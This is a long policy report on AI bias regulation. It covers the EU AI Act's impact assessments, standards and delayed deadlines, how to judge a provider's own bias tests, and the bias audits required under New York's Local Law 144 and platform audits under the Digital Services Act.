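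The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, such as education or health care. It also applies to any company that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Other private deployers are exempt, as is anyone using a high-risk system for critical infrastructure. A city that recruits staff with Merel's software must do the assessment, but a supermarket chain that does so is exempt. A bank must do it for its credit-scoring system but not for its hiring software.

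The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form. The Commission asked for comments on a draft of this form in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Public authorities must also put a summary in the EU database, although entries on policing and migration are not public.

This gives outsiders some information that Merel's own assessment would not, but Article 27 does not require a deployer to measure anything. A city could write that the software might disadvantage women and that recruiters will review its rankings, without calculating a selection rate. In similar cases, the city may also rely on the provider's existing impact assessment. If it copies Merel's, it will also copy any mistakes Merel made.

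### What a harmonised standard does

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Using one is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. They can rebut this presumption with evidence. A provider that chooses another method must show that the method is good enough.

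The presumption applies only to the AI Act. If a rejected applicant sues an employer for discrimination, the court applies the equality directives and national law, and the employer cannot win simply by showing that Merel followed a standard.

In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems. *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, by the European Parliament's research service, reports that they missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026. Merel can use it to organise its bias tests, but the standard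 doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable.

The standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC opened it for public comment in October 2026. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises it as covering "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias in data and models. The summary gives no numerical limit, so Merel cannot rely on it to treat 0.80, or any other ratio, as a European pass mark.

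The standard's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording could allow companies to decide which biases count. If Merel's specification mentions sex and age but not ethnic origin, Merel might treat a gap between ethnic groups as outside the standard. The word "includes" leaves room for a broader reading, and Article 10 in any case requires Merel to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, including bias that its specification leaves out.

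*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) argues that the standards' interpretation of fairness will in effect determine what compliance means. So it matters who writes the standards and who can object to them. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

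Objections to the draft may also come too late for the first edition. CEN and CENELEC announced a temporary procedure for delayed AI standards in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the national members support a draft during the comment stage, the organisations can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next edition. If they use this procedure for the bias standard, a provider could gain the presumption of conformity by following a text with known but uncorrected faults.

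### The new dates and the exemption for older systems

The requirements for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, it postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market have longer to comply, and some may never have to. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that a provider put on the market or into service before the new requirements apply has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union explained in the amendment that this exemption covers a whole "type and model". If Merel lawfully sells one copy of an older version in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to new customers without the bias checks, provided the design stays the same. For systems intended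 for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The exemption can discourage a company from correcting bias. Suppose Merel discovers that the older version of its software penalises career breaks. If it redesigns the scoring, an authority may consider the change significant, and Merel would then have to complete the full assessment, which it can avoid by leaving the software alone. Employers facing claims under equality law may still press Merel for a correction, but only if someone detects the discrimination. Many providers will lose the exemption anyway because they update their software often. The amendment does not specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change to its design.

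### The case for the delay and the case against it

The legislators justified the delay by pointing out that neither the standards nor many of the national authorities were ready. Companies would have had to guess what the requirements meant, and some might have paid for compliance work they later had to redo. Authorities in different countries might also have interpreted the same duty differently. These problems would have been hardest on small companies like Merel, which cannot easily afford specialist lawyers or a second round of tests.

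The main argument against the delay is that providers do not need a standard to look for bias. Amsterdam compared wrongly flagged applicants by sex and nationality without one, and a company can also complete the Annex VI procedure without one. The delay gives providers 16 more months to sell hiring and credit-scoring systems without the checks. Equality law protects applicants during that time, but the provider may not have kept the test reports that could help them prove a claim.

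The extra time may also be too short. The draft bias standard came out for comment only about 14 months before the new date, and the standards organisations had already missed two deadlines.

The argument for waiting is strongest for biometric systems, because without standards their providers need notified bodies, which the member states were slow to designate. It is weaker for hiring software, whose providers assess themselves whether or not standards exist. The exemption for older systems makes the delay harder to defend, since a system launched during the extra 16 months can stay outside the requirements long after December 2027. Legislators could have postponed the requirements but limited the exemption to systems launched before August 2026. That would have given providers more time to prepare without giving them a reason to rush untested systems onto the market before the deadline.

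## Judging a developer's own bias evaluation

Most high-risk systems in the EU will go on sale after a bias test that only their provider has designed, run and judged. A customer, journalist or equality body that obtains the results has to decide how much to trust them. A provider can mislead readers without lying, because its interests, its choice of test and the limits of its knowledge can all hide a gap between groups.

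### A stake in the result

A provider that finds a large gap may have to delay its product, pay for repairs or explain the gap to customers, and this affects how carefully it checks its own work. If a test shows that a hiring tool selects too few women, the team has good reason to look for an error in the test, but it has little reason to look again if the test shows no gap. Errors that hide a gap are therefore more likely to go uncorrected than errors that falsely show one, even if everyone on the team is honest.

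*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models these incentives mathematically. A provider decides how open to make its system to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. Its customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and an authority can punish the provider only if evidence of harm exists. In the model, the provider makes the system exactly as open as its customers' purchasing rules require, because more openness costs money and makes punishment more likely. Customers who cannot easily switch to another product have less use for evidence of harm, so they monitor less, and the provider then spends less on reducing harm.

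In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, a system without any precautions has a 60% chance of causing harm. The provider reduces this to 37% if switching is difficult and to 27% if it is easy. If independent audits also increase the risk of punishment, the provider removes the harm completely. They chose these numbers for illustration, so the example shows why a provider might stop at visible compliance, but not how often this happens.

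For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed ten people who work for developers of general-purpose AI models. One said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. The same person said that evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. One provider in FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had not written internal guidelines on fundamental rights because too few customers had asked about them. The AI Act will force such companies to test, but they may still not want to find bias.

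### Choosing a test that the system will pass

Suppose a hiring tool assesses 1,000 applicants. It selects 30% of the 500 who are under 40, 30% of the 400 who are between 40 and 54, and 15% of the 100 who are 55 or older. If the provider compares applicants under 40 with everyone else, the selection rates are 30% and 27%, an impact ratio of 0.90. If it compares the oldest group with everyone else, the ratio is 0.50. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who saw only the first would not suspect a problem.

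*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) compares this practice with "p-hacking", in which scientists try one analysis after another until they get a statistically significant result. A provider can keep the same measure and change the groups, as in this example, or keep the groups and try different measures. Meding and Hagendorff demonstrated the second approach with American survey data and a model that predicted use of medical care. Of twelve measures, four pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against Black people, so someone who wanted a particular answer could have found a measure to support it. The dispute over COMPAS also involved conflicting measures, although Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of choosing one dishonestly.

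They also simulated a model whose accuracy was 70 percentage points higher for one group than for another. Three of the twelve measures, including the comparison of selection rates, still showed no bias.

Unlike most scientists who p-hack, a provider usually wants a non-significant result. The Bonferroni correction, which guards against false alarms, can therefore help a provider hide a gap. In the survey data, one measure showed a gap of 12.1 percentage points between racial groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. Meding and Hagendorff applied the correction for all 134 characteristics in the data, including whether people were widowed. The interval widened to between −9.3 and 33.4, so the gap was no longer significant.

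A provider can also, deliberately or not, make a system look fairer in testing than it is in use by building many versions and keeping the one with the smallest measured gap between groups. This is called "D-hacking", after the title of a 2024 paper cited in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024). Suppose a provider builds 20 versions of a model, each of which would select 30% of men and 24% of women in the long run, and tests every version on 500 men and 500 women. The measured gaps will vary by chance around 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.8 points. If chance affects each version independently, the smallest of the 20 gaps will on average be less than 1 point. The effect is weaker if the versions make similar decisions about the same applicants, but the chosen version will still tend to look fairer than it is. To estimate the true gap, the provider has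 to test that version again on new applicants.

Meding and Hagendorff recommend that developers choose and justify the groups and measures before seeing any results. A developer could also register this plan with a neutral party. The AI Act already requires providers to set their measures and thresholds in advance, but it does not require them to send anyone a dated copy.

Meding and Hagendorff are less certain whether developers should publish every measure they calculate. Contradictory figures can confuse readers, but omitting some can hide a moral choice. In a provider's bias report, omitting figures is the greater danger, because an outside reader cannot tell which ones are missing. A provider that considers a measure unsuitable can publish the result and explain why it gives that result less weight.

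### Decisions that the provider never sees

Even an honest and well-designed test covers only what the provider can observe. In Amsterdam's pilot, a new bias against women appeared once the welfare model assessed real applications. A software firm could easily miss such a change because its customers hold the records.

According to interviews for FRA's study, a company that develops software for asylum authorities could not check whether the information its system picked out was associated with protected characteristics, because it had no access to the necessary data. In another case from the study, a user of a system that searches asylum interviews for security risks sent the results to the security authorities and never heard back. Without that feedback, neither the user nor the provider can calculate how often the system wrongly raises suspicion about people from a particular country.

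A user noticed that software for assessing children's reading might underrate pupils who speak another language at home, since they may not know certain words or references. The user asked the provider to change the texts and to let schools record which pupils were second-language learners. The provider needed the user's knowledge to make the test fairer.

### What providers and deployers know about discrimination

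FRA's study is useful because its researchers asked people who build and use such systems what they assess. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the researchers conducted 38 interviews about systems in five EU countries, with 11 providers, 10 deployers, 5 people whose organisations were both, and 12 experts. They also discussed AI with 18 members of the public.

None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some also tested for bias, and awareness of discrimination had grown since a similar FRA study in 2020. But the assessments were often informal. One user of an asylum system called it an "unspoken premise" that the system would not compromise the right to asylum or to equal treatment.

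| Field | Interviews, including experts | What providers and deployers said about bias | A right that they overlooked or dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 10 | All mentioned bias, data protection or both | Two providers saw no risk to the right to asylum |
| Education | 6 | All acknowledged a risk of bias | Right to education |
| Employment | 7 | Bias was their main concern, especially by sex, age, nationality and ethnicity | Freedom to choose an occupation |
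| Law enforcement | 6 | One of three mentioned bias but said that audits had found none | Presumption of innocence |
| Public benefits | 9 | Five of eight raised it without prompting | Right to social security |

People in recruitment had the most experience with bias, but they struggled to measure it. One provider used nationality as a proxy for ethnic origin and admitted it was a poor one. A deployer who had to choose a metric said that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". Another deployer had tested for bias by sex and age, but the results led to no new measures or policies.

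Some interviewees misunderstood the law. One thought a system was not high-risk because it did not process personal data, and another thought so because safeguards had removed every risk. The AI Act does not exempt systems on either ground. Interviewees also relied heavily on human oversight to prevent harm. In most cases, it was unclear why they had chosen particular safeguards or whether anyone had tested them.

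Insiders and outsiders sometimes disagreed about the same type of system. A user of software that estimates prisoners' dangerousness said two audits had found no bias in its variables, but an expert said the software appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk levels. An expert who had helped develop software for detecting false reports to the police considered its risks very limited, partly because officers are biased too. An independent expert worried that officers' bias could enter the software through the reports they write. The study does not settle these disagreements, but they show why a bias report should not rely on the developer's opinion alone.

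FRA considers self-assessment limited because some companies may look for loopholes and do the minimum, while others lack the legal knowledge or practical experience to recognise a risk. Guidance and training can help companies that lack knowledge, but not those that are reluctant to look for risks. FRA wants independent bodies to oversee self-assessments, but these bodies also know too little about how high-risk systems work in practice, so it calls for public investment in research and bias testing.

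The study's sample was small, and the researchers had difficulty finding people willing to take part. Those who refused may have had weaker procedures, in which case the study would understate the problem. FRA also promised anonymity, so readers cannot check what an interviewee said against the system itself. The interviews took place before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems applied, and practice may improve once they do. Oversight was not the focus of the study, so the recommendation for independent bodies rests partly on FRA's reading of the law and only indirectly on the interviews, although some interviewees raised the need for outside checks themselves.

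### What developers publish and what outsiders find

A company has little reason to make its bias tests detailed if nobody outside it reads them. Reuel and colleagues compared how thoroughly developers and outsiders report on the social effects of general-purpose AI models, which many specialised products depend on. They examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored the reporting on each of seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for an evaluation detailed enough for readers to understand and interpret the results. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

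The comparison exaggerates the difference between developers and outsiders. The researchers gave a developer zero for every topic it left out. But they found outsiders' work by searching for studies of these topics, so they missed outsiders who had tested nothing. The scores also measure how much detail a report contains, not whether its methods are sound. The figures are good evidence that developers publish little, but weaker evidence that outsiders test better.

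Reporting on bias has become less detailed at several companies. Meta, for example, described its tests in detail for its early Llama models but gave only vague information for the most recent one in the study. Across the industry, the average score for bias reporting fell from 0.94 in early 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter, though only 11 models in the study came out in that quarter.

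Outsiders concentrate on popular models, especially American ones, and Reuel and colleagues warn that less prominent models get far less scrutiny. The same probably applies to specialised products. A small company's hiring software may never attract an independent researcher, so the company's own report may be the only evidence about it.

### A developer certifies its own emotion recognition system

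Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) give an unusually full account of a self-evaluation in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. They rebuilt software that recognises emotions in faces, originally part of an art installation in which a film's story changes with the viewer's expression. They then assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, covering six areas, including fairness and reliability.

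The process exposed serious faults. The photographs in the original data had no labels for race, sex or age, so the researchers could not compare groups. The original model chose the right emotion out of four 54% of the time, but its average confidence was only about 27%, barely above the 25% it would have had if it rated all four equally likely. The researchers added photographs, used software to label people's race, sex and age, and built a much larger model. Accuracy rose to 68% and average confidence to 79%. The new model was 70% accurate for women and 66% for men. The researchers concluded that it met the catalogue's requirements for fairness and reliability.

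The published figures give reason to question the verdict on fairness. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white people but 62% for Black people, so the model made mistakes about a quarter more often with Black people. Autischer and colleagues called this gap acceptable without saying how large a gap would be too large. They had set a minimum of 60% for overall accuracy, but accuracy for people aged 70 or older was only 46%. They did not fix this because they could not find more photographs and because older people were not the installation's main audience, though they acknowledged that other uses would require a solution. The software that labelled the photographs may also have put some people in the wrong group, which usually makes gaps look smaller.

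The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the researchers tested the two models on different sets of photographs and the second set may have been easier. Higher confidence is not necessarily a sign of reliability. If both figures for the new model come from the same photographs, its average confidence was 79% but it was right only 68% of the time, so its confidence was too high.

The researchers did not have time to assess the catalogue's four other areas. They point out that passing would not have proved compliance with the AI Act anyway, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. Readers can find these weaknesses because the researchers published their figures and code. An ordinary provider could keep the same information in its technical documentation, which only authorities can ask to see.

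### The case for self-evaluation

Developers have good reasons to test their own systems. They know how a system works, where its training data came from and which alternatives they rejected. One provider of educational software told FRA that it had built its own dataset to include more people from under-represented groups, because ready-made datasets were too uniform. An outsider could not have made that decision. But this knowledge helps mainly to explain and repair a gap. The provider cannot use it to determine how a court would view the gap or what happened to people at a customer's company.

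Developers can also test early, when changes are cheap and the system has not yet harmed anyone. An outsider who starts after launch may discover discrimination only after thousands of people have received decisions. The emotion recognition project supports this, since the researchers found and corrected faults before declaring the system ready. But early testing helps only if the company acts on the results, and the company tends to correct only the gaps it has chosen to measure.

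A third argument is that providers are legally responsible for their systems, so they have a financial reason to test them honestly. How strong that reason is depends on the risk of discovery. Merel, the fictional company in the previous section, faces a maximum fine of €240,000. If it thinks there is a one in fifty chance that an authority will discover a violation and impose the full fine, the expected cost is €4,800, which may be less than the price of a proper test. Losing customers would add to the cost, but only if somebody discovered the problem.

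Burnat and Davidson argue that liability works better if it depends on the harm itself instead of on evidence that the provider controls. This is convincing for accidents, because an injured person knows about the injury, but less so for rejected job applicants, who rarely know how the software treated others. Even if an applicant wins a claim against the employer, the provider pays only if the employer can recover the money from it.

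EU product law has long allowed manufacturers of many toys and electrical goods to assess their own products and declare that they comply. Sending every product to an outside laboratory would be impractical. But these products usually have to meet measurable limits. A laboratory can buy a toy, measure how much lead it releases and compare the result with the legal maximum. No such limit exists for gaps between groups, and an outsider who buys hiring software still lacks the records of real applicants. The comparison with toys would be stronger if a standard specified which figures providers must publish and if authorities regularly repeated the providers' tests.

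These arguments justify requiring providers to test their systems, but not accepting the results unchecked. Outside auditors can also fail, for example if they depend on the provider for money or data, so their reports need the same scrutiny.

### A checklist for reading a provider's bias report

Suppose a provider reports that its hiring tool is "92% accurate for both men and women, with no statistically significant bias". The statement may be true, but it omits selection rates, the number of people tested, and any results for ethnic origin, age or disability. "Accurate" may also mean only that the tool matches recruiters' past choices.

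The following table lists what a reader should look for. A warning sign is a reason to ask for more information before relying on the report, but it does not prove discrimination.

| What the report should contain | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The version, settings and cut-off score that the provider tested | Customers use a newer version or a higher cut-off |
| Who the test subjects were, and when and where the data come from | Only invented people, or applicants unlike those of the customer |
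| What the system predicts and how the provider knows the right answer | Past decisions count as correct without any check |
| Results for each relevant protected characteristic and for important combinations | Only sex and age, or broad age bands with no explanation |
| How the provider determined which group people belong to | Guesses from names or photographs, with no error rate for each group |
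| Reasons for the chosen measures, in a plan dated before the test | A single measure, or reasons written after the results |
| The number of people and the number selected in each group | Only percentages, ratios or a combined fairness score |
| A confidence interval for each main gap | "No significant difference" from a small sample or after dozens of irrelevant comparisons |
| The largest acceptable gap, with a reason | "Within an acceptable range", or 80% presented as an EU legal limit |
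| Failed tests and the number of versions tried | A report that contains only good results |
| The effect of each correction on all groups, measured on new data | Before and after figures from different datasets, or results only for the group that the provider tried to help |
| Results from real use and a date for the next test | Testing stopped at launch |
| A way for an outsider to repeat the main calculations | The provider asks readers to trust a summary or the CE mark |

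## Learning from bias audits and platform audits already required by law

New York City has required independent bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the European Union requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms. The New York audits are more informative about discrimination because measuring it is their whole purpose and researchers have examined them in detail. Both schemes let the audited company hire and pay the auditor, and New York also lets employers decide whether they need an audit.

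### What a New York audit measures

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The law bars employers from using software to help decide whom to hire or promote unless the software has had such an audit within the past year. The Rules of the City of New York specify what the auditor must calculate.

If the software selects applicants, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The groups are men and women, seven racial and ethnic categories, and every combination of sex with one of those categories, so a full audit contains 23 ratios. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate.

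If the software scores applicants, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of all applicants. This can miss a large gap. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest-scoring applicants, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, found this weakness in theoretical examples and in real recruitment data. They found that comparing average scores, as an earlier draft of the rules did, could also underestimate bias. The researchers work for Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits.

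The required audit does not cover age, disability or religion, and it has no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that employers do not have to take any specific action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should test only the software or the whole hiring process, how the auditor gets access to the software, or how to interpret the results.

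The law itself therefore sets this narrow scope. Its defenders can answer that these are minimum requirements. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on its authors' experience as auditors, adds two parts to the New York audit, covering how the company manages the software and what risks the software poses. Some published audits go well beyond the ratios, but an employer that wants the cheapest lawful audit can buy one that covers only the ratios.

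### Who may audit and what the public sees

The Rules of the City of New York require an auditor to be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". People who helped develop, distribute or use the software cannot audit it. Neither can anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a significant financial interest in either. Auditors do not need a licence, and the city keeps no list of approved ones. The employer or the vendor can hire and pay the auditor, and the auditor can also sell them advice.

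Employers must publish a summary of the audit on their website, or link to one. The summary must give the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. They do not have to send the audit to the city, and there is no central register.

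### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer needs an audit if the software's score counts for 60% of a decision and a recruiter's opinion for 40%, but another employer using the same software with the weights reversed does not, and applicants cannot tell which weights an employer uses.

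Civil society and industry groups disagreed about this definition while the city was drafting the rules. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the final draft. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist" because employers could use them to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep the words, and the city did. People with knowledge of the drafting told the researchers that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a weaker definition.

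*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how employers used this freedom. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, which the researchers had chosen at random from a list made up mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
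|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might consider itself exempt, or might have hidden a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell whether such an employer is complying, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of these said the law did not apply to them. The students may also have missed some documents. Their searches often took them through more than 15 web pages, and employers' replies led the researchers to two more audits.

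Employers have a reason to withhold a bad audit result. The law's maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for a legally required audit and then declined to publish it. The researchers also found that one employer had removed an audit with impact ratios below 0.8. This is direct evidence that some employers withhold audits, but nobody knows how many do. Fear of federal enforcement may matter less now that the US government is abandoning its guidelines on disparate impact, but applicants can still sue.

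The city replies that it has seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a law that lets employers exempt themselves without telling anyone produces little evidence either way. A better defence of the law is that it can change employers' behaviour without producing many audits. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this reduced discrimination, because the law requires no figures on the recruiters who make the decisions instead.

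### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits themselves. The researchers collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. A report can contain several audits because an employer may use more than one tool, or one tool for several kinds of job. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

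Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. The city allows test data if there are too few real records, but sets no standard for the quality of test data. Two audits gave no information about how the software treats real people, because one used applicant scores from a random number generator and the other used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

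Audits based on real records can also be misleading. The Rules of the City of New York let several employers pool their data, and an employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed some data or has never used the software. An employer that supplied 50 of 50,000 records could therefore publish an audit almost entirely about other companies' applicants. Gerchick and colleagues usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. Several employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to have published results from the same analysis.

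Missing data are an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity was unknown for some applicants, and in several audits it was unknown for most. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90, but also assesses 500 people of unknown sex. If all 500 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 18% (270 of 1,500) and the impact ratio would fall to 0.60.

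In general, if *x* people are missing from the figures, a group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

Gerchick and colleagues applied this formula to each group in turn and left the other groups' rates unchanged. Where the audits gave the number of people missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case because it assumes that all the missing people belong to one group, which the researchers accept is unlikely. When they divided the missing people between groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure was 28%. In the example above, 250 of the missing people would then be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.72. The calculation shows that some audits cannot rule out a ratio below 0.8, but it does not show that the software discriminated.

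Wright and colleagues found only 9 impact ratios below 0.8 among 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. Much of the difference arises because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. An audit can contain 23 ratios, so many audits will include a low one even if low ratios are rare. Gerchick and colleagues also studied more audits over a longer period. All the low ratios they found involved ethnic groups or combinations of ethnicity and sex, rather than men and women overall, and some of these groups may have been very small.

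The rule that lets auditors leave out groups below 2% is meant to keep small numbers from distorting the results, but it depends on a group's share of the applicants rather than its size. In an audit of 50,000 people, an auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 900, which is large enough for a useful comparison. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had omitted 20% of the impact ratios under this rule, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

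Auditors complain about the data. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. The vendor often holds the records, but the law places duties only on the employer, so auditors had to persuade vendors to cooperate. The city does not allow auditors to guess an applicant's sex or ethnicity, but interviewees said this still happened, often based on names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women, because half the population is. Another interviewee said there was so little guidance on choosing data that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

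The city defends its loose requirements for test data as a way to let good practice develop in a new field. Some auditors took a similar view of the whole law, and one compared it to the first pancake, which is always "pretty awful" but makes the next ones better. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) say other lawmakers should address issues including data reliability and the range of groups covered. Their company, Eticas, sells software for carrying out the audits.

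### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office checks the work of public bodies, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective" in a published review.

The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's public hotline with complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. A small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

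The Comptroller also repeated the department's check of 32 companies that had published audits. The department had found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the way employers had published the results. The department had not used its own procedure for such checks or consulted the city's technology office. Both checks covered only companies that had published audits, so they cannot be used to estimate how many other companies should have done so.

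The department blamed limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and check audits more closely. But it refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out many of these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their main figures agree with DLA Piper's.

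The law was still in force in August 2026. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such software affects employees. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Illinois's human rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in a discriminatory way since January 2026 and required them to tell people when they use it.

### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

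Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. Because this requirement depends on the number of users, a platform cannot exempt itself by describing its software differently, as companies can under the New York law.

The platform still chooses and pays the auditor, but the independence rules are stricter than in New York. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so in the following 12. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform has to give the auditor access to all relevant data and its premises, and answer its questions. In New York, auditors often had to negotiate with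 a vendor that had no duty to help them.

The auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them, whereas New York employers can publish a bad result without acting on it. The platform must also publish the audit report, although it may remove confidential information.

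These audits deal with discrimination only indirectly. They check whether a platform has met its duties under the Act, one of which is to assess serious risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. An auditor can criticise a platform for assessing that risk badly, but the Act does not require anyone to calculate how often men and women see the same job advertisement. The Act also prohibits platforms from targeting advertisements using profiles based on special categories of personal data, but these categories do not include sex. A platform could therefore receive a positive opinion and still show job advertisements mainly to men, the kind of discrimination that the Dutch equality body found on Facebook.

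Auditing a platform's compliance also requires different skills from measuring a gap between groups. Groves and colleagues noted that the management consultancies offering audits under the Digital Services Act were not carrying out bias audits in New York at the time. Holstege and colleagues write that auditors of algorithms generally struggle with restricted data and with uncertainty about which fairness measure to use. The Digital Services Act's duty to provide access helps with restricted data but not with choosing a fairness measure.

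### When the audited company chooses and pays

A voluntary audit from 2021 shows what a cooperative company can offer an auditor and what it can keep out of the audit. Pymetrics, an American firm that used online games to assess job applicants, paid researchers at Northeastern University to examine its software. The researchers and company staff published the results together in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

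The arrangement gave the researchers access to the source code, so they could check directly whether pymetrics tested its models for gaps between groups, as it claimed. They concluded that it did. They could not have learned this by sending invented applicants through the games. But they measured the company against its own standard, which was based on the American four-fifths rule. They did not determine whether that standard was strict enough, or whether people who did well in the games also did well at work. Because the researchers disclosed the payment and the scope, readers can take both into account.

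*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports that the audited party pays for most outside audits of algorithms. The paper grades an auditor's independence from 0, for a company that reviews itself, to 3, for an auditor that is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and has an enforceable right of access. An outside firm paid by the audited company gets a 2, so the usual New York audit and the EU's platform audits both fall short of the top grade.

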